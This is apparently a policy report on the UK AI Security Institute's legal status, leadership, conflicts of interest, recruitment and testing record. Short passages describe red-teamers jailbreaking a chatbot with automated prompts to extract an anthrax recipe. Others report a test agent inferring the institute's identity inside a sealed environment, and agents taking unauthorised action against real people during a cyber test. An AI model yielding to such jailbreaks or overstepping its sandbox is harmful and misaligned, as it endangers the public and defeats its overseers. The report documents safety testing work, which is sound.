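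The move to the Cabinet Office brought the two interests closer together. In September 2026, the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the prime minister's group for overall AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The taskforce is supposed to use AI to increase economic growth as well as manage its risks. Having a safety researcher as an adviser probably improves the taskforce's decisions, but it also makes it harder to describe the institute as a detached source of evidence.

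Defenders of the directorate can point to de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's two directors warned Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques. The public could read it almost at once, which is a good record for any government laboratory, but only because Burnham chose to release it. A prime minister who disliked the message could have kept it private, and the directors would have had no legal right to publish it.

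The Tony Blair Institute's position paper recommended a statutory body with operational freedom and limited political control. It opposed making the institute a regulator, arguing that companies would stop cooperating with a technical body that could also punish them. It cited a warning from DSIT's own history. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government unit on data and AI, was supposed to become independent but never did, which the paper said had made it less effective. The paper suggested the National Data Guardian as a model, because the Guardian issues guidance while another body enforces the law. The comparison is limited, since the Guardian is one person with a small office and the institute is a large research organisation.

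The other argument for a statutory body is continuity when departments are reorganised. When the government abolished DSIT, the Institute for Government complained that the ministry had only just recovered from its previous reorganisation, and that moving responsibilities again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. ARIA's change of sponsor in 2023 suggests that such moves are easier for a statutory body, because its staff keep the same employer and its contracts stay valid.

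But a separate legal identity gives a body little protection from its funder. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is an independent charity with its own chair, but it relies heavily on public money. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair asking for a new focus on defence and national security. The institute reorganised itself accordingly and removed 78 projects from its portfolio, as Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported. Kyle had no legal power to order these changes. If a law put the AI Security Institute at arm's length from government but let ministers decide its grant each year, they could put the same pressure on it.

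Independence would not necessarily lead to fuller publication either. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, when MPs asked the government to name any models the institute had been unable to test, the government answered that many of the details were commercially sensitive. An independent body that relied on the same voluntary agreements would have to keep the same information confidential.

Objectives fixed in law can also hinder an institute in a field that changes this fast. If Parliament had written the institute's 2023 priorities into an Act, its staff might have needed an amendment before they could work on new developments in the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors recognised this problem and wanted any bill to leave most technical details to expert bodies.

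Parliament could also protect the institute's findings without moving its staff. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law gives its inspectors control of their own investigations and requires them to publish their reports. A similar rule could require the institute's director to publish certain findings, with exceptions for secrets, and leave everything else as it is. This would deal with the strongest objection to the directorate, though it would not secure the budget.

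### The arm's-length plan of 2024

Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. By September, as the Tony Blair Institute's contributors noted, the press was reporting that DSIT planned a bill to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and make AISI an arm's-length body.

Kyle confirmed the plan at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. The bill would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the newspaper's report, as copied in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Tech Monitor described the change as independence from DSIT, then Kyle's ministry.

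He gave MPs a fuller explanation on 3 December. The institute would have long-term objectives set in statute and would stay out of party politics, safe from "any Minister of the day, including me". He said it needed independence to concentrate on testing before release, and would not interact with ARIA or with the Regulatory Innovation Office, a DSIT unit that helps regulators keep up with new technology. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors had supported the same legal form but disagreed about its purpose, and wanted the AI institute to have a legal mandate to share information with regulators.

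Kyle took care not to alarm the industry. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reported the next day that companies would face no stricter conditions on safety testing than they had already accepted. Ministers could have made the institute an arm's-length body without a bill, by turning it into an executive agency. They needed Parliament only to set its objectives in statute and protect it from future ministers.

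The government's promise became less specific over the winter. On 10 January 2025 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply to its inquiry as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*, ministers said in the reply that they intended to legislate to put the institute on a statutory footing and strengthen its role in leading voluntary work with developers. A statutory footing would not necessarily make the institute independent, since an Act can give duties to a unit that remains inside a ministry. On 3 February a ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 3rd February 2025* (2025), still promised legislation but said only that it would "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute".

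Later that month The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align themselves with the new Trump administration, which disliked AI regulation. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a larger bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. Ministers had tied the institute's independence, which was fairly uncontroversial, to very controversial rules for AI companies, so it was delayed along with them.

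Arm's-length bodies were also losing favour in government. In March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the abolition of NHS England, the largest of them, to bring the health service back under ministers' control, and in April the Cabinet Office began reviewing all the others. Creating a new one in the same months would have been awkward. Kyle, the minister who had argued for the plan, moved to the business ministry in September 2025.

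His successors have described the institute's place in government as an advantage. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told MPs that ministers were building "deep capability in Government, with the AI Security Institute", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*. In September the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In a statement to Parliament in October, Narayan praised the institute's independent testing, meaning independent of AI companies. He announced new work on cyber defence and AI incidents but no change to the institute's legal status.

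Pressure for legislation has continued, but mostly over other questions. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* reminded ministers of Kyle's promise to make the leading companies release their safety data. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's defences against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models. None of the ten headings concerns who should own the institute.

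## Filling the top posts: chair, director, chief scientist and chief technology officer

No law created the institute, so none specifies who must run it or what that person may decide. ARIA's founding Act, by contrast, requires a chair and a chief executive. By the end of 2026, ministers and officials had used this freedom to create posts at the institute, rename them and leave them empty.

### What each post is for

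The chair is an outsider with access to the prime minister but no legal powers. Ian Hogarth, who took the job in June 2023, had founded the concert-listings company Songkick before he became an investor. He had no legal board to lead, so his influence depended on who would listen to him. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a Downing Street meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast AI was advancing. In 2023 the government needed a chair whom those companies would take seriously and who could persuade researchers to join the civil service.

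The director runs the unit. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. The director advises ministers, deals with the intelligence agencies, decides what Britain wants from other countries' institutes, manages the budget and about 200 staff, and is accountable to MPs.

Until 2026 the institute had a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and one or more research directors. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer from October 2023, built up the technical teams and their programme of work. Yarin Gal, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, was the first research director. Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, followed him.

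Irving later became chief scientist, and his account suggests the job was more like in-house consulting than running a laboratory. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he says that about 80% of his technical advice at first concerned safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The rest ranged from the statistics of tests to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, 20% of his advice concerned alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend, and 80% concerned a broad mix of the institute's other research.

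In June 2026 the institute advertised a new post that seems to combine much of Irving's job with much of Leung's. *Chief Research Officer*, the AI Security Institute's job advert, lists choosing the research priorities and dealing with the AI companies among the duties, and makes the holder "personally accountable" for the institute's scientific impact. The chief research officer and the director are "equal co-leaders". This improves on the old arrangement because a minister who doubts a result would know which scientist to ask.

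The co-leaders have equal rank, but the institute offered the director between £100,000 and £162,500 a year and the chief research officer between £230,000 and £240,000, at least £67,500 more. It expected the director to stay for three years and the chief research officer for one, though neither expectation is binding. The chief research officer's higher salary and shorter term probably both reflect what an AI company would pay the same person.

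Nate Burnikell took the new post of chief strategy officer that August. Leung became vice-chair, also a new post, at the end of September, with a brief to give strategic advice on AI safety and security.

### Who has held the posts

The table counts time in post up to early December 2026, and counts directors only from the institute's founding in November 2023.

| Holder | Post | Came from | Dates | Time in post | Next job |
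|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investment | June 2023 to at least June 2026 | At least 3 years | Apparently still chair |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Prime minister's private office | November 2023 to August 2025 | 21 months | Director general for AI in DSIT, then head of the AI Taskforce (2026) |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ | September 2025 to August 2026 | 11 months | GCHQ |
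| Henry de Zoete | Director | Adviser in DSIT | August 2026 onwards | About 4 months | In post |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | October 2023 to September 2026 | 3 years | Vice-chair of the institute, with a part-time Stanford fellowship |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford | 2023 to some time before November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | Google DeepMind | 2024 to about June 2026 | About 2 years | Resolution, a research organisation |
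| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford | 2024 to at least June 2026 | About 2 years or more | No departure announced |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | The institute's research unit | August 2026 onwards | About 4 months | In post |

Irving probably stopped being the institute's chief scientist around June 2026, but the exact date is uncertain because published accounts overlap. The institute's *About* page still listed him as chief scientist that month. On 29 June the podcast 80,000 Hours recorded an interview that introduced him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Resolution's announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, names him among the founders but still describes him as the institute's chief scientist, so he may have held both positions for a while. By November the institute's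 *Careers* page called him the former chief scientist. He has said that he will continue to advise the institute.

De Zoete is the director. Hogarth is probably still chair, since the institute listed him in June and the Cabinet Office did not mention a new chair when it announced a vice-chair in September. Nobody has publicly replaced Leung as chief technology officer or Irving as chief scientist, and the institute has not named a chief research officer.

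De Zoete and Burnikell signed the institute's November letter to Andy Burnham, about the limits of safety techniques, as its "Directors". In June the institute had advertised for one leader from science and one from administration. De Zoete comes from politics and start-ups. Burnikell is a career civil servant who knows the research well. According to his UK government biography, he set the institute's research strategy and led its technical teams before his promotion. Neither has the "significant body of research work in frontier AI" that the institute wanted in a chief research officer.

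The institute had no publicly named head of science in a year when it gave the prime minister its gravest advice so far. The gap may be due to routine hiring delays. A senior researcher may have to work out a notice period and pass security vetting, and the advertisement warned that hiring could take longer for someone who did not meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

### How they got the jobs

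Ministers can choose a chair or a personal adviser more or less as they like, but the law requires ministries to recruit civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. A regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this rule. It allows exceptions, mainly for short-term posts, secondments from other employers and returning former civil servants. A ministry can also fill a post by moving someone who already works for the government.

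Ministers chose Hogarth as chair. In August 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made Leung his AI adviser, and a year later Burnham's government made her vice-chair. Ministers apparently chose her too. The first two directors came from other government jobs. Ilott knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall, which the scientists did not. He had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, running the Downing Street team on domestic affairs, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. He had also worked on strategy in the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce.

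Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and had led an AI research laboratory. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also mentions crisis leadership during terrorist attacks. He went back to GCHQ after 11 months, so in practice he was on loan to the institute, whatever the formal terms. Such a loan gives a civilian unit someone the intelligence agencies already trust, and is much faster than a hiring competition. It also makes the director's next job depend on his old employer.

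The government did not announce Beaumont's arrival. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the institute confirmed it only after a journalist asked, about a month after he had started. Until then, MPs and the public had little chance to question his appointment.

Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called the choice of Beaumont a step towards security and defence and away from safety. That is a lot to infer from one temporary appointment. Beaumont said he wanted the institute to be an authority for decades, and his successor came from business and politics.

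The 2026 competition for director was much more open. Candidates sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then had an informal interview, a take-home task, a session with staff and a final panel. The institute advertised the post in early June and had a director in August, which is quick for a senior government job.

De Zoete presumably won that competition, but he entered it as an insider. He had led the work to set up the institute as Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He was already working in DSIT, the ministry that was hiring, and Ilott, the senior official responsible for the vacancy, was the institute's founding director. These connections don't make the result unfair, because he was an obvious candidate and the rules are supposed to allow obvious candidates to win. But they do show how small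 the group at the top of British AI policy is.

DSIT was less open about how de Zoete had joined the ministry that March, as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked whether the ministry had advertised the post or considered anyone else. DSIT replied only that it had followed the recruitment rules. It could well have done so without holding a competition, because de Zoete had been a civil servant under Sunak and the rules let ministries bring back former officials.

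A Labour government hired de Zoete even though he had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. A director whom both main parties have employed is useful to an institute that has to survive elections, but a career official's politics would have raised fewer questions.

It is less clear how the institute recruited its senior scientists. Gal and Summerfield came from a university, and the institute takes people on secondment and consulting contracts as well as ordinary employment. For the post of chief research officer, it offered an "alternative appointment route" to candidates who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules. The advertisement for director did not include this offer. Ministers seem to have been more willing to make exceptions for scientific ability than for the job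 of running a government unit.

### Leung's two jobs

Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and became OpenAI's governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud. She had been the institute's chief technology officer for almost two years when Starmer made her his AI adviser on 18 August 2025. She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. She would report directly to Starmer and to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

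This helped the institute considerably. A test result normally passes through a director, a director general and a minister's office before it reaches the prime minister, and each of them can soften it or hold it back. Leung had overseen the researchers who produced the results and could explain them to Starmer herself. Companies dealing with her also knew that she had his attention. The institute listed work with the prime minister's AI adviser among the benefits of a job there, and the line was still on its careers page in November 2026, after she had given up the post.

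The most obvious drawback was that she, the institute's most senior technologist, became part-time while it was growing fast. A month later, the institute also had an interim director.

Her two jobs also had different purposes. The institute looks for dangers in AI models, while a prime minister's adviser has to help the government get economic benefits from AI. When Leung stepped down, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute, for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has chosen for data centres. Some of the companies that might use those data centres also make the models she was responsible for testing. Her knowledge of the tests may have improved her advice on investment, but it is harder to be sure that her work on investment never influenced the testing.

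Leung's case was not unique. As director general, Ilott was responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities", the ministry's work on promoting the technology. But balancing competing aims is part of a director general's job, whereas Leung was doing that while also running the tests, and the people who run the tests are supposed to report what they find.

The chain of command was awkward too. In August 2025 the institute's director answered to officials in DSIT, while Leung, its chief technology officer, had direct access to the prime minister. If the two had disagreed about a model, Leung would have had better access even though the director was formally responsible. There is no sign of such a disagreement, but a government copying the arrangement should decide in advance whose view goes to the prime minister as the institute's own.

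Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office called "personal circumstances". She had combined them for a little over 13 months, under two prime ministers. The government promised to appoint a new AI adviser in due course but did not mention a new chief technology officer. Because one person held both jobs, the institute lost its senior technologist and its colleague in Downing Street on the same day, in the month it was trying to recover its access to American models. The government reduced the loss by keeping her as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She also became a part-time fellow of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

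The double role was probably worth trying, but it is a poor arrangement to rely on. Burnham asked for the November letter when nobody was doing both jobs, which suggests that the institute can get the prime minister's attention without sharing staff with him. Leung's part-time role at the centre of government may have helped, but a regular meeting between the director and the prime minister would provide much of the same access with fewer conflicts.

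### Investors and former employees

The institute's leaders can have two main kinds of conflict of interest. They may own part of a company that gains or loses from the institute's findings, or they may have worked for a company that the institute tests.

The government had a plan for managing Hogarth's conflicts of interest ready on the day it appointed him. But an investor's holdings change, and he was still chair three years later. The institute's leadership page calls him "a leading tech investor and entrepreneur" and doesn't list his holdings, so readers can't tell from it whether the government has kept the arrangements up to date.

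The usual remedies are to sell the investment or to stay out of decisions that affect it, known as recusal. Selling resolves the conflict more fully, but shares in private companies can be hard to sell. Recusal works well for a council that considers hundreds of planning applications, because a member can miss one. The institute deals with only a handful of important companies, so a chair who stepped aside whenever a company he had invested in came up would miss much of the business, and his judgements about its rivals would still affect the value of his shares.

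De Zoete is a newer case of the same problem. His biography says he has invested in more than a hundred start-ups but does not name them. Many start-ups now build their products on the models the institute tests, so a delay to a model's release could cost them money even if they have no direct link with its developer. Most of these stakes are probably small, and some of the companies will have nothing to do with AI. But because he runs the unit every day, he has more opportunity than an outside chair to affect its work. He also moved within five months from a job attracting investment to one examining the products of some likely investors.

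MPs have started asking about such cases. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about Clifford, who had joined Anthropic in a lobbying role and intended to remain chair of ARIA. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. The institute's leaders need a clear answer at least as much as ARIA's do, because the institute tests Anthropic's products, while ARIA funds researchers.

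The second kind of conflict is harder to remove because it comes from a person's past employment. Leung came from OpenAI, and Irving led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. A former employee may still own shares, think well of old colleagues or want to return one day. Former employees can also be biased against a company, since some leave because they have come to distrust it. If Irving had stayed out of all work on his former employers' models, the institute would have lost its chief scientist's advice on two of the world's leading developers.

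The defence is that almost nobody else can do the job. The largest models cost so much to train that few people outside the companies have worked on one. Somebody who has never done so may not know which questions to ask, or notice when a company presents a weak test as a strong one. Irving says in *Why I joined AISI* that he had ten years' experience of machine learning and had never worked in government. If ministers had ruled out everyone with such a career, their testers would have depended on the companies to explain the results, which would also have made them less independent.

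This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover every post. Gal and Summerfield came from Oxford, and Beaumont had run an AI laboratory for the state. Only company staff know how developers train and safeguard the newest models, which is a fairly specific kind of expertise. The institute needs several people who have it, but they need not hold every senior post. Scarcity also doesn't justify appointing an investor as chair or director, because many people who don't own shares in start-ups can run an organisation or talk to technology companies.

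These conflicts are less dangerous than they would be at a regulator, because a leader biased against a company cannot keep its product off the market. The worse risk is a report that is slightly too favourable, because the public may never see the tests behind it. Publishing leaders' interests and having a second senior scientist approve any work on a colleague's former employer would address much of the problem with little effort or expense.

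The prospect of a future job can also influence officials. None of the institute's leaders whose next job is publicly known has gone to a company that the institute tests. Given what AI companies pay, many people would have predicted a worse record.

The wider circle has been less separate. Clifford went to Anthropic about a year after leaving Downing Street. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the programme for a committee hearing on 13 October, shows how close the connections have become. Irving appeared for Resolution in the first session, Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic in the second and de Zoete for the institute in the third. Booth-Smith had been Sunak's chief of staff while de Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser. Former colleagues can often be strict with one another, but outsiders have little way of checking when the arrangements between them are voluntary and partly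 confidential.

### What the turnover shows

In the 37 months from its founding to early December 2026, the institute had three directors. An interim held the post for 11 of those months. Neither of the first two directors stayed for the three years that the institute now expects. Leung completed three years as chief technology officer, but she split her time with another job for the last 13 months. Irving stayed for about two years across his two posts. Only Hogarth seems to have stayed since the beginning.

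The numbers are small and the departures had different causes, so they are not evidence of an unhappy institute. DSIT promoted Ilott, Beaumont returned to his old employer, Leung left for personal reasons and Irving wanted to build something new. Ilott's departure was hardly a loss, because he continued to oversee the institute from a more senior post. In August 2026 he became head of the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

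The institute probably had a temporary head for most of a year because Ilott's promotion to director general in August 2025 was also temporary, and a ministry cannot easily fill someone's old job permanently while he may need it back. In June 2026 DSIT was describing him as a director general without the word "interim", and it advertised for a permanent director of the institute. A statutory body with its own board would have been less exposed to this kind of delay, although it might have waited just as long for its first chief executive, as ARIA did.

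An interim director can still make decisions. In January 2026 Beaumont chaired the panel to choose a deputy director for research, according to DSIT's *Deputy Director Research Unit Artificial Intelligence*. The institute thanked him for guiding it "through rapid growth", according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. It also obtained early access to Anthropic's Mythos models during his term. Organisations often praise people who are leaving, so the thanks are weak evidence of how the institute was doing, but the access is good evidence that its work had not stalled. An interim director finds it harder to promise a company or a foreign government what the institute will do in two years' time.

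The departures of 2026 are more worrying, mainly because Irving, Beaumont and Leung all left their posts within about four months, just as the government was abolishing DSIT. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked with the institute's executives on strategy for two years, left in October to run a charity, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Irving also took colleagues with him, and a group used to working together is harder to replace than one scientist. Resolution's founders included members of the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million grant programme.

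Some signs suggest that the changeover caused trouble. In July a Commons committee asked to meet the institute, but nobody confirmed a meeting until September, and the institute then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was no way for a public institution to deal with Parliament. A change of director and the loss of its ministry would explain the delay, though reluctance to meet MPs could also explain it.

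The new posts may not make the leadership much more stable. A chief research officer who stayed only the expected year would have little time to choose a line of research and see the results. The institute has kept some continuity through people lower down, such as Burnikell, who joined before it took its present name and became one of its leaders after three years.

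## Hiring specialists and starting work quickly

The institute's tests depend on its technical staff, now more than 100 people. Recruiting them was hard from the start. In October 2023, Ian Hogarth wrote that persuading leading AI researchers to join the government was the hardest challenge the Frontier AI Taskforce had faced. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in its second progress report.

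### The obstacles

In the civil service, a job's grade fixes its pay band. The institute's policy jobs are a fair guide to ordinary rates in 2026. Its *Strategy Associate* notice offered £47,355 to £52,090, and its *Strategy Lead* notice £54,415 to £64,995.

AI companies pay far more than the institute can. The Star reported in May 2026 that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), roughly a tenth of a $2 million package. Joining can also mean giving up shares. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the newspaper reported that it might soon be worth $900 billion.

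Companies also hire faster. AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A ministry normally has to advertise the job, leave time for applications and judge every candidate against the same criteria.

Security clearance is slower still, particularly for people from abroad, because recruiters cannot shorten the periods of residence it usually requires. According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten.

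The taskforce also could not avoid these problems simply by contracting out the work. It followed the ordinary procurement rules, under which ministries normally have to invite competing bids for large contracts.

### Paying researchers above their grade

The institute kept the civil service grades and added a second payment on top. These are the rates in the institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice from about August 2026 for researchers who work on controlling AI agents:

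| Technical level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. A level 4 researcher has the same base salary as a newly hired strategy associate but earns about twice as much in total before tax. At level 7, the allowance makes up almost half of total pay, and the researcher earns £45,000 more than the minimum salary for the institute's director. The institute keeps these jobs outside the government's pay framework for other digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

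The employer's pension contribution is generous, at 28.97%, but it applies only to the base salary, not the allowance. At level 7 it comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance counted.

A higher base salary does not necessarily mean higher pay either. Around April 2026 the institute advertised level 4 jobs with a base of £42,495 and a total of £85,000 to £95,000. By August the base was £4,860 higher and the allowance £4,860 lower, leaving the total unchanged. The new rates were worth only about £1,400 a year more to a recruit, all of it in pension contributions. The usual ceiling for senior technical staff was already £145,000 in August 2025, according to the institute's *Research Director* notice (2025), although the institute would consider more for that post.

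Independence from government would not have solved the pay problem by itself, because an independent body can set its own pay scales but still needs funding to meet them. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, which is outside the civil service, advertised a job in its defence and national security team at £45,505 to £51,465, working on a government programme of AI security research. The job may have been more junior than most at the AI Security Institute, but the salary would be too low even for the AI Security Institute's level 3.

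The institute therefore competes by offering access to unreleased models from several companies, which someone working for one of those companies would be unlikely to get. It also offers freedom from product deadlines, the chance to publish, and contact with the people who make government policy. When Irving joined, he still thought direct technical work on safety was critically important, but he argued that coordination was important too and had too few people working on it. These attractions appeal most to researchers who already worry about AI risk, which probably makes the institute's staff more committed, and perhaps less varied in outlook, than a team hired on salary alone.

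### Hiring without an open competition

The first recruitment drive was informal. When he became chair in June 2023, Hogarth asked AI specialists and safety researchers on Twitter to get in touch through an online form. He mentioned the £100 million and the coming summit, according to a forum post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. By January 2024 the institute was advertising for research engineers, research scientists and team leaders on Civil Service Jobs, the government's vacancy site.

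The institute asked the Civil Service Commission in 2024 for exceptions to open competition in hiring. DSIT argued that the institute had an urgent task and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

The two organisations then tried what the Civil Service Commission calls class approvals. The Commission agrees in advance to a type of job and a method of choosing people for it, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute may then hire a small number of people within those limits without an open competition for each. The institute reports back, and the Commission checks that it has kept to the conditions. After the first trial went well, the Commission expanded it and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

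This tradeoff seems sensible. The institute still tests its candidates, arguably harder than a ministry usually would, but people who might have applied may never hear of the job. As the main public safeguard, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above. Nearly all the institute's researchers are below that level, so outsiders cannot see how many of them were hired this way. The Commission calls the trial a success but does not report how long the institute now takes to hire someone.

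Hiring someone probably takes the institute more than a week. Candidates for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and between two and four interviews. Civil service interviewers often expect candidates to structure their answers rigidly, describing a situation, a task, an action and a result. The institute does not insist on this format for non-technical jobs, which makes the process less unfamiliar to outsiders.

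### Short stays and outside help

Exceptions are meant to bring in specialist skills for a fixed period, and the institute has treated this limit as an advantage. A researcher may well be more willing to spend a year in government than to change careers. Some staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty". When the institute advertised for a research director in 2025, it asked candidates to commit to at least 12 months and offered a possible secondment, in which an employee works for another organisation and keeps the original job.

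The taskforce relied heavily on such arrangements in 2023. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern AI, came on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped to plan the research and returned to academic work and campaigning after six months. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury's recruitment in October 2023, but she had also stepped back by the following February, when Hogarth (2024) wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that they would find other ways to collaborate. Short commitments let the taskforce assemble a team in weeks, but the institute then had to keep replacing people.

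Outside groups supplied tests that the Frontier AI Taskforce had no time to develop. The taskforce announced its first partners in September 2023. They included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already examined whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and gather resources, and Trail of Bits, a security company, which worked on the connection between AI and hacking. There were 11 partners by the end of October and more than 20 by February 2024.

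These groups gave the taskforce working methods before it had a full team of its own. In its progress reports, the taskforce did not give contract values or explain how it chose its partners, beyond inviting other organisations to come forward. An explanation would have been useful because some of these groups belonged to the same small field of AI safety research that the taskforce was recruiting from.

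The institute later found ways to pay for results without hiring anyone. In October 2024 it opened a grant scheme offering up to £200,000 a project. In a blog post the next month, it announced a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities and for software that helps models act as agents.

### How the teams work

In August 2025 a new research director could expect to run one of three technical teams, or propose another. One team studied safeguards, another studied cyber attacks and autonomous systems, and the third studied control, meaning ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it tries to get round its overseers. Each director sets the team's direction and is responsible for the quality of its work. According to early job notices, engineers worked inside the research teams, so the people writing the software for a test worked alongside the people designing the test. Staff in London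 are expected in the office at least three days a week.

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung (November 2024), describes several kinds of test that the institute runs on a model. It uses automated tests with hundreds of questions to gauge the model's abilities quickly. Specialists then question the model in depth about particular threats. In the slowest kind of test, the institute gives some volunteers an AI model and measures whether they get better at a potentially harmful task, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. By November 2024, the institute had evaluated 16 models and could run several exercises at once.

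The red team, which tries to break through models' safeguards, can work quickly. One day in May 2026, four of its members asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. It shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. The team's leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who came to the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

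Civil service rules still slow the institute's hiring. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, but it must apply the usual civil service nationality rules to everyone else. All recruits need a criminal record check and basic security clearance before they start. The institute also strongly prefers people who are eligible for the next level of vetting, which usually requires having lived in Britain for two years. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth mentions "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without listing them, though a list would have been more helpful to other governments.

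Some caution is worth the delay. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Later that year it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described new security measures and acknowledged that more work remained. An institute that tests dangerous systems quickly needs people with the authority to stop a test, though haste may have had nothing to do with the incident.

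### From announcement to results

The dates below come from government and institute announcements, starting with the one in which the UK government committed the first £100 million.

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers announce the taskforce's funding | 0 |
| 18 June 2023 | Ministers name the chair | 55 |
| 7 September 2023 | First progress report | 136 |
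| 2 November 2023 | Launch as the AI Safety Institute | 192 |
| 5 February 2024 | The institute reports that it has begun testing models before release | 287 |
| 20 May 2024 | First published evaluation | 392 |
| 19 November 2024 | First published report on a named model's pre-deployment test | 575 |
| 13 April 2026 | Results for Claude Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced the model | 1,085 |

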